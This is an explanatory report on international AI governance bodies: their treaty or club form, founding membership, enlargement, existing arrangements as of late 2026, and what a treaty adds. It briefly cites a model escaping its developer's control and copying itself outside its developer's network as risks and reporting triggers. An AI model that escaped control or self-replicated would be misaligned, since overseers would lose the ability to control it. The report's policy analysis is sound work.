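# Treaty organisations and informal clubs for governing advanced AI: legal form, founding membership and later enlargement

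## What is decided when states found a body for advanced AI?

An international body for artificial intelligence (AI) is an arrangement through which governments share information about the technology, agree on rules for it or develop it together. Such bodies range from organisations with a treaty, a budget and a headquarters to groups of ministers who meet once a year and issue a statement. The ones under debate in late 2026 would deal with advanced AI, also called frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that developers expect to follow them.

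Governments consider a joint body because advanced AI is developed in a few countries but its risks reach many others. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the development of advanced systems and chips is concentrated in a handful of countries, yet borders do little to contain access to many models. A government with no frontier laboratory is still exposed to AI-assisted cyberattacks, or to a model that escapes its developer's control, and its regulators can do little about either. A government that hosts the laboratories can regulate them but worries that its own firms will slow down while foreign competitors carry on. Both may want a joint body, but for different reasons, and they may not want the same one.

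In autumn 2026 the heads of leading laboratories themselves called for limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities in three steps: placing outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among democracies, then coordinating with authoritarian governments. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of rival developer OpenAI argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. They would also require safeguards before each increase in capability.

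Companies made these proposals but cannot carry them out alone. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult and will need government support. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Karpf (2026) makes a less friendly argument for involving governments. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* agrees that the commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning it and questions whether the industry should police itself at all.

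### What the body would do

Proposals differ a great deal in what they want a body for. The literature review *International AI Institutions* sorts forty-nine of them into seven models, while the Carnegie Endowment makes do with four functions. For decisions about membership and legal form, five tasks are worth keeping apart:

- Sharing incident reports. Governments or companies tell one another when a model has behaved dangerously or someone has misused it. The United States has taken steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Incident reporting is also part of the Manchester Compact, a British proposal for the country's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).
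- Setting testing standards. Members agree which tests a model should face before release and what counts as passing.
- Verifying limits. Verification means checking whether members do what they have promised, for instance whether a laboratory has stayed below an agreed ceiling on capabilities.
- Developing AI jointly. Members pool money, chips and researchers and build advanced systems together.
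- Distributing benefits. Countries without laboratories of their own get access to models or computing power, or a share of the income.

A body's task largely determines which states must join. Two states are enough to run a hotline, but limits on the most capable systems mean little unless both the United States and China accept them. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore makes those two the initial members of its governing council. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) similarly argues that Britain can lead on its G20 plans but needs American and Chinese support. Joint development favours leaving rivals out, since states are reluctant to build their most sensitive technology with them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) deals with this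 by dividing the work among an international agency, a separate agreement on secure chips, and a development project for the United States and its allies. A single body that did all of this would face conflicting membership requirements.

Verification is probably the most demanding task on the list. A model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) helps explain why a promise to slow down depends on it. Two firms each choose a speed of development between zero and one. A safety threshold, representing the progress of safety research, advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the risk does not fall as the firm moves further past the threshold. A firm's profits grow with its own capability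 at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate β.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and at the threshold. Pacing along it together gives them at least as high a payoff as racing forever when the effective hazard of racing (the constant disaster rate that would give the same payoff) is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). This expression is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing, which is the speed they give up multiplied by the rate at which joint progress raises their profits.

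That is not enough to produce restraint, however. Over a middle range of risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. The racing equilibrium disappears only at high risk. Secrecy makes cheating more attractive, because a firm that can hide its internal progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But the model has only two players, so it is little help in predicting how a group of twenty or a hundred states would behave.

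### Legal form, breadth and growth

Once states have a task in mind, they still face three choices, which public debate often runs together.

One decision is the body's legal form. A treaty organisation is a body that states found by a binding agreement, usually with its own budget, staff and legal personality (the capacity to sign contracts or bring claims in its own name). An informal club is a selective group of states that meets and acts on shared understandings without a founding treaty. The distinction is not always sharp, since some treaties have only a small secretariat and some informal groups employ permanent staff.

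States also decide the body's breadth, meaning how many states belong to it and how varied they are. Twenty rich democracies make a narrower group than twenty states that include strategic rivals. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that the restricted forums now active on AI inherited their membership rules from earlier work, and selected states either for their economic weight, as in the G7 and G20, or for their region, as in the European Union and the African Union. Neither criterion takes account of whether a state has a frontier laboratory or makes the chips that such laboratories use.

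States can combine either a binding or a non-binding arrangement with either a small or a broad membership, and bodies outside AI provide examples of all four combinations. Intelsat, the satellite communications venture, began in 1964 with binding agreements among a small group of states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, also rests on a treaty but has about 180 members. The G7 brings together seven large advanced economies without a founding treaty. The Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles for exploring space, are a non-binding political commitment, and Uzbekistan became their 77th signatory on 19 October 2026, according to *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (Shaw, 2026).

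| | Narrow membership | Broad membership |
|---|---|---|
| **Treaty** | Intelsat at its founding | International Atomic Energy Agency |
| **No binding treaty** | G7 | Artemis Accords in 2026 |

Four examples show that each combination is possible, but not that each is equally easy to reach. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) provides some broader evidence from AI itself. It scores fifteen AI instruments and institutions for breadth, from 0 for a club to 1 for universal membership, and for formalization, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The Council of Europe's AI convention and a statement on AI by the BRICS group of emerging economies both score 0.40 for breadth, but the convention gets four points for formalization and the statement one. At the universal end,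 UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics gets three points and China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 gets one. Across all fifteen cases, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.35, a weak tendency for broader arrangements to have fewer formal features. This figure is weak evidence because Guey and colleagues chose prominent cases rather than a random sample, and their score counts formal features rather than measuring legal force. The G7's code for AI developers, for example, gets three points although it is voluntary.

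The remaining choice is how the body will grow. The table shows bodies at one point in time, and their positions can change. The Artemis Accords, for example, had eight signatories in 2020 and would then have belonged in the left-hand column. Founders can leave such changes to chance or write rules for them. The most important are rules for accession, the procedure by which a state joins a body after its founding. They cover who may apply, which members can refuse an applicant, whether a newcomer must accept the existing rules as they stand, and whether it then gets a vote on changing them.

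An international body can grow in two ways. Enlargement (or horizontal expansion) adds member states, as when NATO admitted Finland in 2023. Deepening (or vertical expansion) makes the body's rules more demanding or more binding. An AI body would deepen, for example, if its members had been reporting incidents voluntarily and then agreed that they must report every serious one within three days.

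Both bear on depth, which is how far a body's rules require members to act differently from how they would act without it. A rule is deep if it makes a laboratory abandon a training run it would otherwise have finished, and shallow if it requires laboratories to publish safety policies that they all publish anyway. Depth is different from legal form, since a treaty can bind its parties to do very little, and a few governments can informally agree to do a lot.

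Demanding rules make it harder for a body to grow. A few founders with similar interests may be able to agree on such rules, but each later member brings interests of its own. If new members get a veto, the rules may weaken to what the least willing member will accept. States that are offered no say may prefer to stay out. A group that never enlarges avoids this problem but leaves some future developers of advanced AI outside its rules. Whether a narrow group can grow and still keep its original commitments is therefore a question for the founders, who write the first admission rules, as much as for whoever is in office when states apply.

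### Two meanings of "club"

Much of the argument for starting small borrows from the theory of clubs, and "club" has two meanings. The economic meaning follows James Buchanan, who in 1965 analysed groups that share a benefit and can exclude outsiders from it. Economists call such a benefit a club good. The usual example is a fenced swimming pool, where people who do not pay cannot swim. Because swimmers get in each other's way, the members at some point have good reason to stop admitting more. An AI example would be a jointly built model that only the members' governments may use.

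In diplomacy, a club is often a small, selective group, regardless of what it provides. Guey and colleagues use the word this way when they place "club" at the opposite end of their scale from "universal".

A group that diplomats call a club may lack the members-only benefits that economists require of one. Green (2015), in *The strength of weakness*, found that some climate initiatives had fluid membership and few such benefits. Green calls these "pseudo-clubs" but argues that they can still be useful. They can attract many users because joining requires little and sanctions are minimal, and they can do technical work such as settling how to measure emissions. A body that published testing standards for AI would probably resemble them, since any country can copy a published test.

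Arguments go wrong when they switch from one meaning to the other. For example, some argue that a small group of AI states should go first because outsiders will want to join once they see what members have. This works if members have a club good. If members only restrain their own laboratories, an outsider benefits from a safer world without restraining its own, and its companies may win customers from members' slower companies. This is free-riding, which means enjoying the benefits of others' restraint or spending without contributing. Keeping the group small does nothing to discourage it.

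The opposite mistake is also possible. Members of Buchanan's club limit their numbers because their shared pool gets crowded, but bringing one more state under the rules does not reduce the others' protection from an AI catastrophe, so crowding is not a reason to limit membership for safety. There may be other good reasons to keep a founding group small, such as faster negotiation or the secrecy of what members share.

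Most serious designs for an AI body would mix benefits that members can withhold from outsiders, such as chips, access to models and inspectors' findings, with one that they cannot, a lower risk of disaster. Political scientists call a group a "voluntary club" if its main purpose is to produce a public benefit of this kind and it gives members something exclusive in return for helping. A body that verified limits on AI and gave compliant members access to advanced chips would be one. How many states joined would depend on whether they valued the access more than the freedom they gave up, and a state with a frontier laboratory would give up much more than a state without one.

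## Which international AI bodies exist now?

Outside the European Union, whose AI Act is binding law for its member states, no international body can yet order a frontier laboratory to do anything. Governments have built overlapping arrangements, most of them informal and almost all founded since 2020. Several have gained members quickly, but few have expanded their members' commitments over time. Governments that agreed to do more have usually done so in a smaller group alongside the original one.

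### The two treaties

The older of the two AI treaties is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. Parties to the convention commit to keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for example by assessing risks to human rights and giving people a way to complain when a system has harmed them. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the European Union were among the ten signatories on the first day, and Canada and Japan signed in February 2025.

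Signing the convention only signals that a government intends to be bound by it. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. No signatory ratified it in its first year. Guey and colleagues class it as "operating" in their June 2026 comparison of AI institutions, but they apply that label to every case except one, including mere declarations, so the label is not evidence that the treaty binds anyone.

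Even in force, the convention would impose few duties on frontier laboratories. Each party decides whether to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or to deal with those companies through other measures. National security activities are exempt, and so is most research on systems that nobody outside the developer can use yet, although some of the worst risks from advanced AI might appear at that stage. States that took part in the negotiations can simply sign the convention, but any other country outside the Council of Europe needs an invitation, which requires the unanimous consent of the existing parties.

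China leads the other treaty body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, and for a year no other country publicly committed to joining. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, with its headquarters in Shanghai. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026).

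AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. At most one other founder can therefore be from Europe, the Americas or Oceania, so nearly all the governments that run the older AI bodies, including the United States, have not joined.

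WAICO's purpose is mostly to distribute benefits. Chinese statements promise wider access to AI and help for countries without the skills and equipment to use it, and describe the organisation as open to any sovereign state. Before the signing, Guey and colleagues predicted that, if this description was accurate, members would mostly be developing countries, the founding agreement would set no political condition for entry, and few members would also belong to the Western-led Global Partnership on AI. The list of founders matches the first prediction. It fits the last less well, since Brazil and Serbia had both joined the Global Partnership.

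The expectation about entry conditions matters most for WAICO's growth. Even with a promise of openness, it is unclear who will admit newcomers or whether they will have a vote, and it is too early to say how demanding membership will be. Guey and colleagues gave WAICO one point out of five for formalization in June, but that score is out of date because the July agreement gave WAICO a legal basis and a list of founders.

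### Clubs of advanced economies

Fourteen countries and the European Union founded the Global Partnership on AI in June 2020, declaring a shared commitment to human rights and democratic values. The partnership brought government officials and outside experts together on practical projects. By 2023 it had 29 members. In July 2024 it merged with the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a treaty organisation of mostly rich democracies that had hosted its secretariat from the start. The combined partnership had 44 members, including non-OECD countries such as India, Brazil and Singapore.

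Membership thus roughly tripled in four years, and an informal club became part of a treaty organisation, but members' obligations hardly changed. Members support the OECD's AI principles, a recommendation that is not legally binding, and take part in joint work.

The G7 brought other governments into its AI work without admitting them as members. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, it launched the Hiroshima process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The code covers, among other things, testing before release, security, and reporting of a model's limits. In May 2024 Japan set up a Friends Group for governments that support the process. The group started with 49 countries and regions and now has more than 50. Its members can endorse the code and discuss how to apply it, but they have no vote on its contents, which the G7 wrote.

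The Hiroshima process is also one of the few existing arrangements to have deepened. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting system in which companies describe how they follow the code, and twenty organisations filed the first reports that spring. The step is modest because reporting is voluntary and companies face no penalty for poor answers. The system applies to companies rather than to the governments in the Friends Group, which may be why that group's growth did not hinder it.

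The network of national AI safety institutes is narrower. Its members are government bodies that test advanced models or study how to test them. Ten members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They run joint tests and compare methods. Guey and colleagues scored fifteen cases for breadth, and the network had the lowest score, 0.25.

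The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the name used in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The British and American institutes had also dropped "safety" from their own names in 2025, becoming the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network's new name suits its technical work well enough, but gives less indication of what members should do with the results. Each government still decides for itself whether to act on a worrying test result.

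### The summits and the United Nations

The AI summits have no founding treaty and no fixed membership. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable.

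The statement at the Paris summit in February 2025 was about inclusive and sustainable AI. Around sixty governments and organisations signed it, but the United States and Britain did not. India hosted the next summit in February 2026. The summits gained signatories as their focus moved away from catastrophic risk. The change of hosts explains this shift at least as well as the dilution that critics of enlargement predict, because each host government writes its own agenda. A signature at one summit also creates no duty at the next, so there was little for new participants to dilute.

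The United Nations has two AI bodies, which the General Assembly created by resolution in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of forty experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and others. Neither can impose rules. All 193 UN members can take part in the Dialogue from the start, so enlargement is not an issue for it. It could develop only by deepening cooperation, and the governments that object to this can also take part.

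### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure AI's supply of minerals, chips, energy and computing equipment, has grown fastest. It does not focus on the safety of models. The United States launched it in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Australia, the United Kingdom, Israel and Singapore, while the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended without signing, according to Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains*. By its second summit in June 2026, the group had expanded to 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

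A country joins Pax Silica by signing its declaration, as the Netherlands did in June 2026. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026), the signature formalised Dutch membership, which is meant to strengthen economic security and keep the country's leading role in chips. At the same summit, a wider group of 35 countries signed a separate statement on the opportunities of AI (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026).

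The founding text seems to have changed slightly. In the original, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, the second paragraph recalls President Trump's call for a new era of American economic diplomacy. A later copy of the *Pax Silica Declaration* on a Lithuanian government site omits that paragraph. The omission would make the text easier for other governments to sign, but it does not change what they promise. Bean notes that critics have called the group non-binding and unfocused, and its membership inconsistent because it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

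Part of the group made a more substantial change on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration. The first reports, such as EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), counted nine governments. The US State Department lists ten, as does Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The ten are the seven founders of Pax Silica plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

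The ten countries agreed to treat the security of their technology and infrastructure as a shared responsibility and to work together against economic coercion and supply disruptions. According to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), the declaration covers ports, energy systems and manufacturing know-how as well as chips, and the State Department proposed five working groups to carry it out. It contains no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission expected to sign within days, although some EU governments worried that the American rules were too broad and might restrict Europe's freedom to regulate.

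Pax Silica is a useful case for studying whether a narrow group can grow and keep its commitments. Its membership more than tripled in half a year, and the group as a whole took on no new duties. Fewer than half the members made additional promises, which are still political. All the founders were among those members, so enlargement did not stop them from making further commitments together.

| Body | Legal form | Founders | Later membership | Main undertaking | Change in obligations |
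|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | Treaty | 10 signatories on the first day, September 2024 | Canada, Japan and others signed in 2025 | Keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | None |
| WAICO | Treaty | 29 states, July 2026 | Too new to judge | Cooperate on access to AI and on its governance | Too new to judge |
| Global Partnership on AI | Informal, now within the OECD | 14 states and the EU, June 2020 | 44 after the 2024 merger | Support voluntary principles and joint projects | Little |
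| G7 Hiroshima process | Informal | G7, 2023 | More than 50 in the Friends Group | Promote a voluntary code for companies | Voluntary company reports since 2025 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Informal | 10 members, November 2024 | Still narrow | Compare and develop tests | None, despite the new name |
| AI summits | Informal | 28 states and the EU, November 2023 | About 60 signatories in Paris in 2025 | Differs from summit to summit | Company safety promises in 2024 |
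| UN panel and Global Dialogue | General Assembly resolution | All UN members, August 2025 | Universal from the start | Assess evidence and hold discussions | None |
| Pax Silica | Non-binding declaration | 7 states, December 2025 | 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan | Cooperate on supply chains | Further promises by ten members in November 2026 |

### Two logics of membership

The bodies in the table also have different entry requirements for states. Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared these requirements across fifteen cases, which they chose to represent Western-led bodies, universal ones, regional strategies from the Global South and Chinese initiatives. They used each body's public documents to record how it admits members and what its priorities are.

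An index of orientation rates each document's emphasis on five principles at 0, 0.5 or 1. It adds the ratings for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracts those for rights and safety, so scores can range from −2, for a body concerned only with rights and safety, to +3. The EU's AI Act scored −2 and WAICO's proposed design +2.

Cases with similar entry tests had similar priorities. The Council of Europe convention, the Global Partnership, the Hiroshima process and the safety institutes' network admit members on the basis of shared values, and all four scored between −1 and −1.5. WAICO, China's earlier Global AI Governance Initiative, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the UN bodies are open to every state, and they scored between 0 and +2.

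Guey and colleagues describe these as two approaches to membership. In the first, states that already agree write rules for themselves and accept that few others will join. In the second, any sovereign state may join, and members accept vaguer common norms so that more states will take part. They argue that WAICO's design is new because no working multilateral body has open entry, no values test and an agenda centred on development all at once.

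The distinction describes the two ends of the field better than the middle. The BRICS countries' statement on AI comes from a closed club but scored +2, the same as WAICO, so closed membership does not by itself lead to a concern with rights and safety. A single team assigned the scores and has not tested whether other readers of the same documents would assign the same ones. The team also had to compare WAICO's stated intentions with the finished legal texts of other bodies, and new organisations tend to describe themselves favourably.

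The index is also harder to use for advanced AI because it combines rights and safety in one score. The Council of Europe convention and the Hiroshima code both scored −1.5, although one mainly protects people from misuse of AI by public authorities and the other contains a request that developers test for dangerous capabilities, so a body's orientation is a poor guide to whether it would restrain an AI laboratory.

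The entry tests still matter to founders, because a group that admits only states sharing its political values cannot later bring in China without dropping the test or pretending that China has passed it. This hardly matters for a group that exchanges research methods, but if a group hopes to limit the most capable models everywhere, the test would exclude the most important applicant. The Bletchley summit avoided the problem by inviting China from the beginning, but it required very little of those who attended.

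### The dispute over a new body

By autumn 2026, governments disagreed about whether to create more international AI bodies. On 1 September, as innovation ministers gathered in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, a White House official said the United States, which held the G20 presidency, would press members not to establish new institutions to govern AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, calls this a procedural argument because the United States was objecting to bodies that might write rules, rather than proposing different rules. Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety.

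The ministers agreed on a statement the next day. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists its six topics as pro-innovation policy, technology for prosperity, workforce skills, intellectual property, standards, and investment in industry and supply chains. Ministers also adopted the Carolina Principles, which call on countries to fund basic research and help bring technology to market. RYT9's *G20 เห็นพ้องหลักการส่งเสริมนวัตกรรม AI เตือนกฎเข้มงวดเกินไปอาจฉุดเทคโนโลยี*, a Thai news report drawing on the Japanese agency Kyodo, adds that the statement warned against regulating emerging technologies too strictly. This was close to what Washington wanted, but governments that want a new body could sign the statement without contradicting themselves, because a warning against strict rules does not rule one out.

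China supported the statement, but at the meeting its vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, called for a global governance system based on broad consensus, with the United Nations as the main channel for setting AI standards, according to 第一财经's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). Jiang also defended open-source AI as a way to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. When the San Francisco Declaration appeared in November, the Chinese foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive circles and to drawing lines by ideology, 凤凰网 reports.

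The United States and China are both somewhat inconsistent. The United States opposes new institutions for governing AI but has built a supply-chain group that has its own working groups. It seems to object to bodies that could constrain its companies rather than to international groups in general. China prefers the United Nations but has founded a separate organisation in Shanghai. It has less reason to object to exclusive groups that include it.

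A third group of governments wanted to go further. On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories included Norway, Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in a version that the Dutch government released the next day.

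They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

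The last request is cautious because it calls only for exploring an institution, not founding one. It also leaves membership open, since the fairly small group of governments that made the call addressed it to the whole United Nations and did not say whether they would go ahead alone if the others declined. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, trace the initiative to personal contacts among a few leaders. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Mark Carney of Canada, who agreed within ten minutes. Carney had his own proposal for a "technology stability" body that would help set norms and limits.

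Starting with a few people who trust one another makes that kind of speed possible, but Stanciuc points out that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. Nearly all the leading laboratories are in those countries, so the signatories could ask for mandatory testing but could do little to impose it on the most capable models where they are developed.

On 9 November, France issued the Paris Call for AI safety and security with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. All five partners had signed the September text. Ten companies also joined, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, as did four civil society organisations and research institutes. The participants pledged to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and build a shared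 public repository.

These promises are more specific than the September requests, and some of the companies they cover have accepted them. Again, fewer states made the stronger commitments. The Paris Call is still a political declaration, open to new endorsements, and verification remained a sensitive subject. The French text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the areas that urgently need results. The same sentence in the Canadian version lists only transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The difference may be only an editing slip, but any agreed limit would depend on verification.

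The camps overlap. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the September call and the San Francisco Declaration, so they are willing to work with Washington on supply chains and with others on a possible oversight body. States can join more than one club, at least while membership requires so little of them.

Britain wants to bring the camps together. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that its ties with the European Union, the United States and China, and the expertise of its AI Security Institute, could make it an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He has also argued that governments rather than technology companies must take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). Britain signed neither the September call nor the Paris Call on the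 day of its release. That may help it as a broker, although it did sign the American-led declaration in San Francisco.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out the proposed Manchester Compact on 30 November. Besides incident reporting, it would ask countries to ensure that people can intervene in advanced AI systems and to have independent evaluators check for safety, according to EconoTimes. The next day, IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) reported his warning that AI could outpace human oversight. The British government intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This avoids burdening British companies alone, but Britain could be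 left without the law if countries fail to agree.

The United States holds the G20 presidency before Britain and will host the leaders' summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December 2026, according to *Саммит G20 во Флориде 14-15 декабря 2026. Обновляется* (Волков, 2026). Any statement there about new institutions would become the starting point for Britain's negotiations. Britain will host the next summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026).

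The G20 is an informal club whose members include both the United States and China. A compact made there would cover the right states, but it would only be a political promise unless they later turned it into a treaty. Britain could probably design incident reporting that needs no new institution, which might satisfy Washington. Independent checks are harder to arrange without one, because governments would have to agree on who counts as independent and whether to trust an evaluator chosen by a rival.

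## What does a treaty add, and what does it cost?

A treaty with the same wording as the Manchester Compact would bind the G20's members in international law. But it would not necessarily make their promises clearer or give anyone the job of checking whether they kept them. Negotiators settle those things separately, so asking only whether to have a treaty overlooks them.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

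*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) divides legal form into three dimensions. Obligation means that a rule legally binds states, so that others can judge their conduct under international law. Precision means that the rule defines unambiguously what it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation means that states have authorised a third party, such as a court or a secretariat, to apply and interpret the rules, resolve disputes and possibly make further rules. Hard law is high on all three dimensions, or at least on obligation and delegation. Soft law covers the weaker combinations.

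Members of an AI body could promise, without a treaty, to report within 72 hours every case in which a model copied itself outside its developer's network. That promise would be precise but not binding. A treaty that required "appropriate measures against severe risks" would be binding but imprecise, and the Council of Europe's AI convention is closer to this. Abbott and colleagues rate some older arrangements as follows:

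| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985 | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security, 1975 | Low | High | Low |
| G7 | Low | Low | Low |

The high/low scale is coarse, and elsewhere Abbott and colleagues call the Helsinki Final Act only moderately precise. They deliberately leave out depth and compliance. They do not assume that harder law is better, since weaker forms may suit states whose interests differ widely.

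### What a treaty can supply

Treaties are supposed to make promises more believable. Lipson (1991) explains in *Why are some international agreements informal?* that, by convention, a government that signs a treaty stakes its country's reputation on keeping it. Hathaway points out in *Nonbinding International Agreements* that even when a court is unlikely to enforce a treaty, a breach can damage a state's reputation and lead others to retaliate. Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* adds that states that take legal commitments more seriously than political ones will also judge other states' violations more harshly.

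Ratifying a treaty is a stronger signal that a government intends to comply when ratification uses up its political capital, because a government that plans to cheat has less reason to go through with it. Ratification is much easier for a government whose legislature never defies it, so American ratification of an AI treaty would probably be a stronger signal to China than Chinese ratification would be to the United States.

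A treaty can also lead to domestic law, which matters for AI because companies own most of the laboratories and data centres, and a treaty binds them only once national law implements it. In 1998 the US Congress passed a law to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention. It lets international inspectors into private American chemical plants and provides for a search warrant if the owner refuses. Congress could pass an AI inspection law without a treaty, but it could then repeal that law without breaking a promise to other countries.

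A treaty also makes it easier to raise money and protect staff. Members of the IAEA must pay assessed contributions, and a member that falls two years behind can lose its vote. Staff who inspect powerful states need immunity, because otherwise a host government could arrest them or seize their notes. Under a 1945 American law, the president can grant immunities to an international organisation only if the United States participates in it under a treaty or an act of Congress, so an informal club would not normally qualify.

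States have occasionally given a treaty body far more than this. The European Commission of the Danube, founded in 1856 to keep the lower river open to shipping, had its own ships, police and courts, according to *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018). It collected dues from passing vessels, borrowed on private markets and issued binding regulations without asking its members to approve each one.

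The other two powers that founders might want are inspection and dispute settlement. Any government can invite foreign inspectors in, but under a treaty it can give up the right to refuse them. Dispute settlement lets someone other than the accused state decide whether it has broken the rules, though members can later disable the procedure. The WTO's appeals tribunal, for example, has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

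Founders can get some of these things without a treaty. *Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) lists 235 borderline cases under its definition of an informal organisation, including some bodies that have a secretariat but no treaty. A small office that collects reports and organises meetings does not need legal personality, because a member government or an existing organisation can employ the staff. Compulsory contributions, immunities and a right to enter private buildings are much harder to arrange this way.

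### Ratification, amendment and loss of control

A government that has signed a treaty usually still has to ratify it. In the United States, the Constitution allows the president to make treaties "provided two thirds of the Senators present concur" (quoted in Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2020, *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements*). With all 100 senators present, 34 can block a treaty. Neither party normally has 67 seats, so an AI treaty would need support from both.

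Presidents can avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement, which still binds the United States in international law. Congress approves some of these agreements by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did in 1945 when the country joined the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Others rest on the president's own powers. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) describes the Senate procedure as slowly giving way to executive agreements over decades, and finds that non-binding agreements are now overtaking both.

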